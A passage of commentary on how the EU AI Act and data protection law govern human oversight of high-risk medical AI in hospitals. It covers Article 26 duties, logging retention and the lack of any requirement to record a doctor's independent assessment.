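Under Article 26, hospitals themselves must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Holm and colleagues note that EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and that official guidance expects the human involved to have the authority to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves every output without looking might not meet that standard.

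The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and hospitals must keep those logs for at least six months. A log could show what a doctor saw from an ECG machine or a mammogram reader before she decided, but a missed cancer may take two years to surface, and the log may have been deleted by then. Article 14 does not require the hospital to record the doctor's own assessment before she saw the system's output.
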